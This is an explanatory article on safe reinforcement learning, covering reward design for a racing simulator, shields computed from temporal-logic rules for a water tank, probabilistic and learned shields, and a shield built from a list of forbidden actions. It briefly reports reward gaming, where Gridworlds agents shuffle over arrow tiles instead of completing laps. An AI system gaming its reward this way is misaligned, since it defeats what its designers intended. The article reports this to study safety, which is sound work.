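# The gap between safety as users specify it and safe behaviour as reinforcement-learning agents learn it

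## What users specify and what agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep the agent from causing harm during and after training. People mostly state safety as rules, such as "stay in the lane", "keep the tank from overflowing" or "never run this command". The agent works with numbers, and a correctly worded rule may have little effect on what it does.

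In the racing simulator TORCS, no control corresponds to the rule "stay on the road". A driving program receives a fixed set of sensor readings, which *Simulated Car Racing Championship* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) lists in full. One reading, trackPos, gives the car's position across the road, with 0 on the centre line, −1 on the right edge, +1 on the left edge, and values beyond those off the road. Nineteen range finders measure the distance to the road's edge, up to 200 metres. The program receives new readings every 20 milliseconds of simulated time and outputs a few control values, including a steering value between −1 (full right) and +1 (full left).

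TORCS has no reward of its own either, so the experimenter has to write one. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, used about the barest version possible: 0 at every step while the car is on the road, and −200 when it leaves, which also ends the run. The reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018) is richer:

R = V cos θ − αV sin θ − κ|p| − βV|p|

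Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the road, p is the value of trackPos, and α, κ and β are weights that the designer picks. The formula rewards speed along the road and penalizes sideways speed and distance from the middle of the road.

Both are reasonable versions of the rule, but they reward different driving. With the 0 and −200 version, a car driving at 0.99 earns as much as one in the middle. The richer formula adds no extra penalty for crossing the edge, so at a given speed and heading, drifting from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the reward exactly as much as drifting from 0.1 to 0.3. If the weights are small enough, a fast car just off the road earns more than a slow one in the middle.

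### The agent's task in numbers

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S (for the car, the possible combinations of readings), a set of actions A (the steering values), a transition function, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In general, the transition function gives probabilities for the next state. Politowicz and colleagues consider only the deterministic case, where τ(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s.

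A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With the lane-keeping reward of Politowicz and colleagues, a car that never leaves the road has a return of 0, and a car that leaves after k more steps has a return of −200γᵏ. They set the discount factor γ to 0.99, so the return is about −181 for an exit 10 steps away, −73 at 100 steps and −1.3 at 500 steps. A full run lasted about 5,000 steps. The user wants the car never to leave the road, but this reward gives the agent a strong preference against leaving soon and only a very faint one against leaving later.

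The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Q(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ₊₁ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

where E stands for the expected value under the policy. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy could just pick the highest one in every state. At the start it has only guesses. In Q-learning, a common training method, the agent acts, receives a reward r, lands in a new state s′, and moves its guess for Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action its policy would choose next. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network holds the guesses, so a correction in one state also shifts the values in similar states.

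Model-free agents learn values directly from experience and have no model to predict outcomes. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one, as Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error*. The car has to leave the road before the −200 can affect the Q-value of the last steering move and, over repeated updates, the Q-values of the moves before it. The training algorithm deliberately adds random noise to the steering so that the agent explores, which makes such exits likely. A designer can let the car crash in a simulator first, or start it off by imitating a human driver, but Saunders and colleagues doubt that either is enough alone. Simulators have to be accurate, which is hardest where people are involved, and later training can bring dangerous behaviour back into an imitated policy.

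Stating a safety constraint may have little effect on what an agent learns, as a small DeepMind experiment shows. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of toy environments on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal, and water breaks it. At every step the agent also received its distance to the nearest water, which the designers wanted to stay above zero even during learning. A2C and Rainbow, two algorithms that were recent at the time, both learned the route, but both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning it. These algorithms are now old, and a better one might fall in less often. But neither had any mechanism for acting on such a constraint, so supplying the distance made no difference.

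### From a rule to a set of safe actions

A designer who cannot accept the falls needs knowledge from outside the reward. That knowledge usually begins with a safety specification, which states what the agent must never do or let happen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) count a rule as a safety specification if every run that breaks it does so irreparably at some definite moment. "The car never leaves the road" qualifies because no later driving can undo an exit. "The car eventually reaches the finish" does not, because a late car can still arrive. Some safety rules concern sequences of events, such as how long a valve must stay open, and designers write those in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

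The specification divides the states into safe ones, the set S_safe, and the rest. In the deterministic case the safe actions in a state s are then

A_safe(s) = { a ∈ A(s) : τ(s, a) ∈ S_safe }

that is, the available actions whose next state is safe. The formula covers a single step, so the protection depends on what S_safe contains. Suppose it contains every state with the car on the road. An action that puts the car at 0.98, pointing outwards at full speed, then counts as safe, and one step later A_safe(s) may be empty. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. S_safe must therefore leave out every state from which a violation is no longer avoidable, and an unsafe action is one that either violates the specification or makes a violation unavoidable.

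Finding those doomed states requires an environment model, which describes how actions change the states that matter for safety. The model can be much simpler than the environment itself. Alshiekh and colleagues use a coarse abstraction with finitely many states, which must allow for everything the real environment might do.

A labelling function is also needed to connect the rule's phrase "on the road" to the number in the state. It takes a state and returns the terms of the rule that are true in it; *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens it to a set of event detectors. With trackPos, the function is one line of code, but for a car that steers by camera it is a vision system, which makes mistakes.

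A shield puts these pieces to work by blocking or replacing unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for it. A preemptive shield comes before the agent's choice: at every step it hands over the list A_safe(s), and the agent picks from the list. A post-posed shield comes after the choice. It lets a safe action through and otherwise substitutes an action from a backup policy, π_shield:

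π_safe(s) = π(s) if τ(s, π(s)) ∈ S_safe, and π_shield(s) otherwise

Either kind of shield should ensure that the specification holds at all times, while interfering as little as possible. A practical advantage of a post-posed shield is that engineers can add it to an agent that has already been trained. A preemptive shield needs an agent that can work with a changing list of actions.

Recent tools automate parts of this work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the environment model for a family of grid environments with a single command. The software then computes the risk of every action in every state and gives the agent a mask that marks each action as allowed or not, based on a risk threshold the user sets. The user does not have to write or read the model. This saves work, but it requires an environment that is already a computer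 program, unlike a public road.

Many researchers do not use shields. Gu and colleagues describe the constrained MDP as the usual formulation of safe reinforcement learning. The designer adds a cost function and a bound, and the agent maximises its return while keeping its expected cost within the bound. With a cost of 1 for leaving the road and a bound of 0.01, a policy that leaves the road in one run out of a hundred is acceptable. This is a weaker requirement than never leaving the road, but Gu and colleagues warn that a bound of zero may ruin performance on the task.

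### Three places where the gap opens

The wording of the problem comes from Politowicz and colleagues, whose method starts from a partial list of bad actions and relies on learning to fill in the rest. They concede that it "does not fully automate the elimination of unsafe actions", but claim that it "reduces the gap between user specification of safety and automatically learned safe behavior". They make this claim in their survey of related work, when comparing their method with earlier ways of removing unpromising actions, and do not define or measure the gap there. The gap seems to cover at least three different failures, which call for different remedies: the written rule can miss what the user meant, the agent's observations can fail to match the rule's terms, and an agent can fail to learn safe behaviour when a shield blocks its unsafe actions.

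#### From what the user means to the written rule

Whoever writes a safety rule for a car has to decide whether the hard shoulder counts as road and whether the car may swerve onto the verge to miss a pedestrian. A shield will enforce the rule even if those decisions are wrong. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, alignment with the true objective, and acceptance of human intervention. Shields apply most directly to constraints. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez argue that no algorithm can make an agent safe if its objective is wrong.

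"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al., 2017) formally defined this failure. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when they are identical but the reward is hard to earn.

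The boat race is a specification problem. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and both algorithms learned to move back and forth over the arrows instead of completing laps. The lava world is a robustness problem, because its reward is correct but the designers moved the bridge across the lava by one cell after training. The agents then ran straight at the lava or kept bumping into a wall. Their average returns were −72.5 and −78.5, whereas reaching the goal gives a reward of 50.

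The two failures look alike from outside, but better learning affects them differently. An agent that copes with the moved bridge earns more reward, so ordinary progress in training helps the designer. In the boat race, a better learner only gets better at shuffling. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest giving specification problems higher priority. The distinction is so clear because they wrote both the reward function and the performance function themselves. They acknowledge that in a real application nobody has the performance function available.

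#### From the rule's terms to what the agent observes

Even a well-written rule is useless without a way to tell when its terms apply. In TORCS, trackPos provides this. The range finders would be harder to use. Loiacono and colleagues warn that the readings become unreliable once the car is off the track, which is when the rule is broken. The optional noise setting adds errors with a standard deviation of 20 metres, a tenth of the sensor's range.

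Most research on agents that follow formal rules sets the difficulty aside. *PlatoLTL* (2026) assumes correct labels, "like most work" of its kind, and notes that in real applications the labels would come from perception and be uncertain. According to *Do It for HER* (2026), somebody has to implement the labelling function separately, and researchers usually treat it as a black box. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) adds that much of the literature assumes that the rule is given and that its terms are observable, and that many methods which drop one of these assumptions keep the other. These works are largely about giving agents tasks, with safety as one use among several, but a safety rule also needs a labelling function.

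Errors in the environment model cause problems here too, because a shield has to know which terms will hold after each possible action. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues covers only environments that behave as the abstraction allows. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says a key limitation of existing shields is that the abstraction is fixed and assumed to be correct. Some newer methods learn the model during training. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that these methods can support provable safety if the learned model has a formal guarantee of accuracy.

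#### From blocked actions to learned behaviour

Even if the rule and the labels are right and the shield never fails, the car may stay on the road and still have a bad policy. When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to record for the action that the agent proposed. The designer can punish the proposal, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that unsafe actions disappear from the final policy. The designer can instead credit the proposal with the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases. With a preemptive shield, the agent never takes the unsafe actions, so their Q-values are whatever the network happens to produce for cases outside its experience.

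Politowicz and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an agent to drive a car with an older type of shield. The agent often let the car's momentum carry it very close to the right edge. They believe the agent was using the shield as a "crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions, though they did not test that explanation separately.

More direct evidence comes from Saunders and colleagues, who trained an agent on the video game Pong while a person blocked every move into a forbidden zone. They then stopped the blocking and relied on a penalty larger than anything the agent could gain in a game. The agent rarely entered the zone after that, but the rate did not fall to zero. According to them, the network forgot what it had learned about the zone once the agent had avoided it for a while, and the agent had to relearn it by going in.

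A car with a permanent and correct shield is safe whatever policy it has learned. But if someone removes the shield, or the car meets a situation that the environment model left out, its safety depends on the policy alone.

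## A water tank controlled under a temporal-logic rule

A shield's guarantee depends on the environment model behind it, as an example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows on a scale small enough to check by hand. A hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the designers do not know how. Every second the agent opens or closes the valve, and it must learn to do this using as little energy as possible.

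### The rule and the abstraction

The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep every new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used temporal logic, the rule has four parts:

G(level > 0)

∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", where a step is one second. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". Under the third line, whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The fourth line is the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

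A single reading of the level is enough to check the first two lines. Checking the other two requires knowing when the valve last moved, which a safety automaton can track. This is a finite-state machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. Six states are enough for the valve, which can be open or closed with two, one or no seconds left to hold that position. Known algorithms translate an LTL safety formula into such an automaton, so the user only has to write the formula.

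Alshiekh and colleagues describe how fast the water moves in the abstraction, which is separate from the rule but also written as an automaton. Given the flow limits, the level changes by 0 to +2 litres each second with the valve open, and by −1 to 0 with it closed. The abstraction leaves out energy use, which has no bearing on safety, and the probabilities of high or low demand. It allows everything the real tank can do, and may also allow things that never happen.

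The rule automaton receives the level as one of three labels: below 1 litre, between 1 and 99, or above 99. In effect, the shield keeps the tank between 1 and 99 litres, slightly inside the written limits.

### The safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a safety game between two players. The environment player decides what the water does, within the limits of the abstraction, and the system player sets the valve. The system player wins if the rule is never violated. They model the environment as an opponent so that the shield must work for every possible pattern of inflow and outflow.

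Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state, and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise state", where the system player always wins. The resulting game has 602 states, which would equal six valve states times 100 water levels, plus the two merged states.

The winning region W is the set of states from which the system player can avoid the error state forever. The standard way to find it is to start with every state except the error state and delete those where some move by the environment leaves no safe reply. Each deletion can expose further states, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes:

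W₀ = F

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ }

F contains the safe states of the game, l is an observation, a is an action, and δ gives the next state. The set never grows and the game is finite, so the procedure always ends.

In the tank, an early round deletes the state in which the level is 98 litres and the valve has to stay open for one more second, since 2 more litres could arrive. A later round deletes the state in which the level is 96 litres and the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, because it can lead to the 98-litre state. If the level is 94 litres and the valve is closed and free to move, opening it could lead to the deleted 96-litre state. Keeping it closed is safe, so the 94-litre state is kept, but "open" is no longer a safe action there.

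The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which up to 6 litres can flow in, and 93 + 6 = 99, while 94 + 6 = 100. A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can drain away. An open valve therefore has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 4 − 3 = 1, while 3 − 3 = 0. Both thresholds follow from the valve's holding time and the flow limits, and neither is written into the rule.

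A preemptive shield gives the agent the actions that keep the game inside W:

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

This has the same form as A_safe(s) for the car, with W in place of S_safe. The shield checks only one step at run time, but the computation of W has already accounted for later steps. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice against the same region. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

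The flow limits also determine whether a shield is possible. The minimum inflow through an open valve equals the maximum outflow, so the level never falls while the valve is open. If the minimum inflow were 0.5 litres per second, the environment player could drain the tank from any starting level, and no way of operating the valve would guarantee that the rule holds. The computation would show this before training began.

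### Two proofs and one condition

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields have two properties. One is correctness, which means that every run the tank, shield and agent can produce together obeys the rule, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. This holds because the run starts in W, every allowed action leads to a state in W, and every state in W has an allowed action for each possible observation. The proof does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it applies equally to an untrained agent and to a neural network that nobody can analyse.

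Minimal interference means the shield blocks an action only if it has to. The proof takes an arbitrary blocked action and constructs another environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. In this environment, every development the abstraction allows has a nonzero probability, so the blocked action carries some chance of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. The real environment could be this one, so the shield has to block the action.

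But "minimal" is relative to the abstraction. Suppose the real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, but the designer cautiously set the limit at 2. The shield would then forbid opening the valve at 94 litres, even though this would add at most 4.5 litres and be safe. A looser abstraction is easier to justify but restricts the agent more.

Both proofs assume that the real tank stays within the abstraction. If it does not, the game moves to the paradise state and counts as won. Alshiekh and colleagues use this convention because the environment player could otherwise win by doing things the designer has declared impossible. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres in one second, for example, the game enters the paradise state, where every action leads to a win. A shield built exactly as described therefore stops blocking actions once the fault occurs. An engineer could attach an alarm or an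 emergency stop to that state, but the proofs do not cover what happens next.

An algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes still converges with the shield in place, because the tank and the shield together form another Markov decision process. In general, the agent has to observe both the tank's state and the shield's, which here includes how much longer the valve must hold its position. The agent often doesn't need to observe the shield's state if the rule concerns only the current state, as the water limits alone do.

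### What the shield costs and what it achieved

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank and in three other domains, using an ordinary desktop computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Task | Safety rule | Time to compute the shield | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
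| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Car circling a block, 480×480 pixels | No crashes into walls | 2 seconds | No crashes with the shield; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; with enough oxygen, do not surface without a diver | – | No violations with the shield; about the same score |
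| Water tank | The four-part rule | Under 1 second | Both kinds of agent found the best policy, the shielded ones much sooner |

The computation takes little time because it ignores everything irrelevant to the rule. The car's position and heading vary continuously, but the only input to its shield is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. In Seaquest, the agent learns from images of the screen, while the shield uses the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers. Alshiekh and colleagues read these values directly from the simulator, so they did not have to extract them from images.

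The game contains one state for each combination of a rule state and an abstraction state, so adding detail to both multiplies the computation needed. Some standard methods for continuous systems scale worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) reports that the computation needed for Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which finds safe regions for such systems, grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

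The shielded agents earned at least as much reward as the unshielded ones in all four domains, but details of the shield affected how well they learned. On the larger grid, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for corrections found the best path. The grid experiments used exact abstractions, which are easy to write for a grid but hard for most machines. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this need is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

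The user therefore supplies three things, which for the tank are a four-line rule, labels from a level sensor, and an abstraction made up of a few flow limits. The software works out everything else, including the thresholds. For a more complicated system, the abstraction is likely to take the most work, and much of the later research tries to automate it.

### Generated and learned models

If the environment is already a computer program, software can translate it into a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* does this for a version of MiniGrid, a library of grid environments, extended with slippery tiles and other moving characters. The software writes the model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. It computes an action's risk as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. If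 every action's risk exceeds the user's threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

One of the test environments is a path beside lava, where the agent slips to one side with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents rarely fell in and soon earned high rewards. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but fell into the lava throughout training. In another environment, an opponent patrols the grid, and the shield assumes the opponent makes the worst possible moves for the agent. With a threshold of zero, the shielded agent consistently avoided capture, while the unshielded one never learned to. All results are averages of five runs.

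The model and the environment come from the same definition, so they match. For environments outside this family of grids, the user still has to write the PRISM model and a function that maps the agent's observations to the model's states. The software also lists every state of the model, which restricts it to small state spaces.

When there is no program to translate, the model has to be learned from data. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) learn it from records of the agent's exploration. A user-supplied function first reduces each record to its safety-relevant observations. The algorithm then arranges the records in a tree, where records that begin the same way share a branch, and merges points whose continuations do not differ significantly in a statistical test. The relative frequencies along the branches become the model's transition probabilities.

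The software uses this model to calculate, for each action, the highest achievable probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. The shield blocks an action if this probability is less than λ times that of the safest available action. For example, if the safest action has a probability of 0.95 and λ is 0.9, the shield blocks any action with a probability below 0.855. The agent continues exploring with the shield in place, and after a set number of episodes the software learns a new model from all the records so far.

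Tappler and colleagues report that the shields prevented many violations on slippery grids as the models improved. This is a much weaker claim than the one for the tank. The initial model has a single state and the initial shield allows every action, so the agent starts without protection. Later shields rely on frequencies estimated from past records, which don't include accidents that have never happened, and the method gives no bound on the error in these estimates.

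Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this by replacing each estimated probability with an interval. They use a simulator to sample every action in every state, then calculate each interval so that it contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. If a transition never occurs in 10 trials, a 95% interval of the kind they use has an upper limit of about 31%. After 20,000 trials without an occurrence, the limit is about 0.02%. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, again by solving a game against an imaginary opponent.

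The guarantee now contains two probabilities. The intervals are right with at least 95% confidence, and if they are, the rule holds with at least the probability the user demanded. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield approaches the least restrictive one as the number of samples grows.

They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. For comparison, they also built shields from the single most likely value of each probability. Agents using these shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small or moderate numbers of samples. Agents using the interval-based shields met the threshold but earned lower rewards while data were scarce. For a slippery version of Pacman, they could not construct a shield from the smallest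 samples. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, too few to measure a small violation rate precisely, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the test.

Even 20,000 trials cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the user has to say which transitions can occur or give a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Either requires the user to supply much less information than a full abstraction would.

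### When the rule allows some risk

For the tank, the designers could require that a violation never happen. On a slippery path, the only actions with zero risk may be useless, so newer shields accept a small probability of failure. But limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose a shield allows any action with at most a 1% chance of disaster, and an agent takes 100 actions that each have a 0.9% chance, with no other risk during the run. The shield allows each action, but about 60% of runs end in disaster.

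*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* makes this criticism of a common type of probabilistic shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. It also proves that the two properties of the tank's shield cannot both hold once the rule allows some risk. The counterexample has five states. A random transition takes the agent from the start state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each offers a safe action and an action that leads to disaster, and the user accepts at most a 0.5 probability of disaster.

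A policy that takes the bad action in only one of states 1 and 2 fails half the time, which is acceptable, but one that takes it in both always fails. Suppose the agent is in state 1 and chooses the bad action. Blocking it interferes with a policy that may be acceptable, but allowing it forces the shield to block the bad action in state 2, which interferes with the policy that takes the bad action only there. The shield observes only the branch that occurred, so it cannot determine what the agent would have done in the other.

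A designer then has to choose which property to weaken. A "pessimistic" shield assumes that the agent takes the most dangerous actions on the branches that did not occur. It is safe but blocks nearly as much as the classical shield. An "optimistic" shield assumes the safest actions there and lets almost everything through, but it does not limit the overall risk. The main proposal is to build a safe shield gradually, starting from the classical shield and adding permissions for choices the agent has made, as long as the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. The permissions can come from existing logs or from the agent's behaviour during operation. In the second case, the shield blocks a new choice the first time and can permit it from the next episode on.

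In one simulation, a delivery drone trained without regard for safety crashed in 24% of runs, above the 20% limit. The classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the drone's choices. A shield with a threshold for each action allowed every choice, so the crash rate stayed at 24%. The shield built from logs allowed 66% of choices and reduced the crash rate to 20%. For a drone that acted at random, however, it allowed no more choices than the classical shield.

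Building permissions during operation slowed the shield to between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. That is still fast enough for many uses. All these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are fully known, which is rare outside a simulation.

Recovery-based shields limit the total risk by giving each step a share of it. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train one policy for the task and a backup policy that only tries to avoid violations. At step t, the shield allows the task policy's action if the backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk of violation below εₜ. The shares εₜ add up to at most ε, the risk the user accepts for the whole run. With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, an equal division leaves 0.0005 per step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider this too cautious in most cases, so in practice they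 subtract only each step's immediate risk from ε and carry the rest forward.

What the method guarantees depends on what the user knows. If the transition probabilities are known, the limit holds from the first step of training. If the software has to estimate them, the limit holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of trials grows in proportion to

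(H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent, ε′ is an error tolerance smaller than εₜ, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is wrong. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 600 states, the first two factors alone give 600 million trials of each action in each state. The theorem is therefore of little help early in training. A third version learns the risk directly, without a model, and its guarantee only applies once learning has converged.

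Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield, when the probabilities were known, with an earlier one that divides the risk among the possible next states. Theirs earned more reward in all four test environments. In a media-streaming task, it kept to the rule in 95.1% of runs (±0.9 points), against a target of 96%. They attribute the shortfall to measurement error. They also returned to Seaquest, adding a rule that the submarine must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. This time the software predicted danger with a model learned from the game, and the violation rate was low. Alshiekh and colleagues had reported no violations, but their rules were simpler and they used exact values from the simulator.

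In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding*, the same two researchers apply the idea to continuous systems such as a pole balanced on a moving cart. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, learns how the system moves. The user supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. The shield lets the agent act if the backup controller could probably return the system to this region within a set number of steps. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which applies once the model's margins of error are accurate, and report no violations on a set of control tasks. The safe region serves the same purpose as the tank's winning region, but here the user has to supply it. Computing one normally requires some knowledge of how the system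 moves, so the dynamics are not completely unknown.

### Repairing a rule whose assumptions fail

These methods help little if the environment changes after the designer has fixed the assumptions. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair*, from November 2025, deals with rules of the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees the following". When an assumption is false, such a rule is satisfied automatically, just as the tank's game is won in the paradise state. The method monitors the assumptions while the agent runs. When one fails, it finds a weaker assumption that fits the observations, using inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples. It then builds a new shield.

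The repair also has to preserve liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Keeping the tank at 5 litres forever would satisfy the four-part rule but supply little hot water. A liveness goal might be GF(level > 50), where F means "eventually", which requires the level to exceed 50 litres again and again. If the repair makes such a goal impossible to meet, as it may, the method weakens the goal only as far as necessary.

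For the tank with the faulty pump, a repaired abstraction would allow for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, and the upper threshold would fall from 93 to 90 litres. The repair could still come too late. If the valve opens at 93 litres and the level reaches 96 one second later, the fault is visible, but the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. Up to 6 more litres can arrive in that time, so the shield must either break the holding rule or risk an overflow.

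## A partial list of bad actions, with learning to fill the rest

A few flow limits are enough to work out which valve settings are safe for the water tank. Comparable limits for a car are much harder to write. A designer could instead list some obviously bad actions, such as steering right when the car is already near the right edge, and let the agent learn the rest in training. Politowicz and colleagues proposed such a shield in May 2024. Their work still seems to be a preprint, with no replication or published critique, so the only support for it is their own argument and experiments.

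They object to the three usual ways of building a shield. Adding a safety penalty to the reward changes the problem the agent is solving, and possibly the best policy. Looking ahead requires a model, which either someone has to write and test or the agent has to learn, and learning it slows training. The work of computing a shield from a temporal-logic rule grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. A list of bad actions needs no penalty, no model and no computation before training.

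### Permissible and non-permissible actions

The idea behind the list was originally meant to make exploration more efficient rather than safer. An untrained agent explores more or less at random, and *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that this wastes a lot of time in regions where the best policy would never go. In *Knowledge-Guided Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Mazumder and colleagues wanted to save that time by using what people already know about a task. They call an action non-permissible in a state if it can never lead to an optimal solution from there. The agent has no reason to keep trying such an action.

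They distinguish two types of permissibility, according to when the agent can make the judgement. Each can be written as a function that returns 1 for a permissible action and 0 for a non-permissible one:

Type 1: f₁(s, a, s′) ∈ {0, 1}

Type 2: f₂(s, a) ∈ {0, 1}

A type 1 function needs the new state s′, so the agent must already have taken the action, whereas a type 2 function needs only the current state and the action. Suppose a car near the right edge steers right. A type 1 function could compare the car's position before and after, and mark the action as bad because the car moved outwards. A type 2 function would reject the action using only the car's position and the steering direction. Mazumder and colleagues built this knowledge into two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms and report markedly faster training.

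Either type can speed up training, since even a judgement made after the action stops the agent from repeating a mistake. Safety requires a judgement before the action, so Politowicz and colleagues use only type 2.

Their definition also counts an action as permissible unless someone knows that it is non-permissible. This default is harmless when the aim is speed, because leaving a useless action off the list only slows the agent down. When the aim is safety, however, it permits every unsafe action that the user forgot to list.

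### Adding safety to the definition

To treat unsafe actions as a kind of non-permissible action, Politowicz and colleagues need them to be bad for the agent's return as well. They get this from a condition on the task, which they call Assumption 1. Every unsafe action must end the episode (one attempt at the task) and earn r_min, the lowest reward in the task. Every transition that is not a failure must earn more than r_min. With S_F for the set of final states, the condition on unsafe actions is

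R(s, a) = r_min and τ(s, a) ∈ S_F, for every a ∈ A_unsafe(s)

They argue that an action with the lowest reward and no future must have a worse return than the best alternative. No optimal policy would then take it, which makes it non-permissible. This lets them put all the actions to avoid into one set:

A_unp(s) = A_unsafe(s) ∪ A_np(s)

A_np(s) contains the non-permissible actions, and "unp" stands for "unsafe non-permissible". The shield replaces any action in the combined set:

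π_unp,safe(s) = π_unp,shield(s) if π(s) ∈ A_unp(s), and π(s) otherwise

This is a post-posed shield that only has to look up the action, whereas an ordinary one has to predict the next state τ(s, π(s)) and check whether it is in S_safe. Politowicz and colleagues think this is also closer to how people think about safety, because in everyday life actions are unsafe, while states are at most dangerous.

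But the person who writes the list now has to do the predicting. The tank's shield also amounts to a short list of bad actions: opening the valve above 93 litres, or closing it below 4. A user who wrote this list from experience might well have set the upper limit at 95, and the tank could then overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues' software derived the correct limit from the flow rates, whereas a user of the permissibility method has to find it without help.

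### What the user writes and what training adds

The user of this method supplies a list of bad actions, a backup policy and a reward that satisfies Assumption 1. To write the list, the user describes each state by a few numerical features, such as the car's position across the road, and decides which values make an action bad. Politowicz and colleagues stress that the list need not cover every state, because the agent is supposed to generalise from its experience of bad actions to similar ones. They say that moving this part of building the shield from the user to training saves a significant amount of human work, but they did not measure how long any of the methods took to set up.

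How the agent could learn about the unlisted actions depends on what it records. When the shield replaces an action, the agent stores the replacement and the reward that followed. It never carries out a listed action, so it has no experience of what happens after one. If steering right at position −0.8 is on the list, the agent records only that steering left from there went well.

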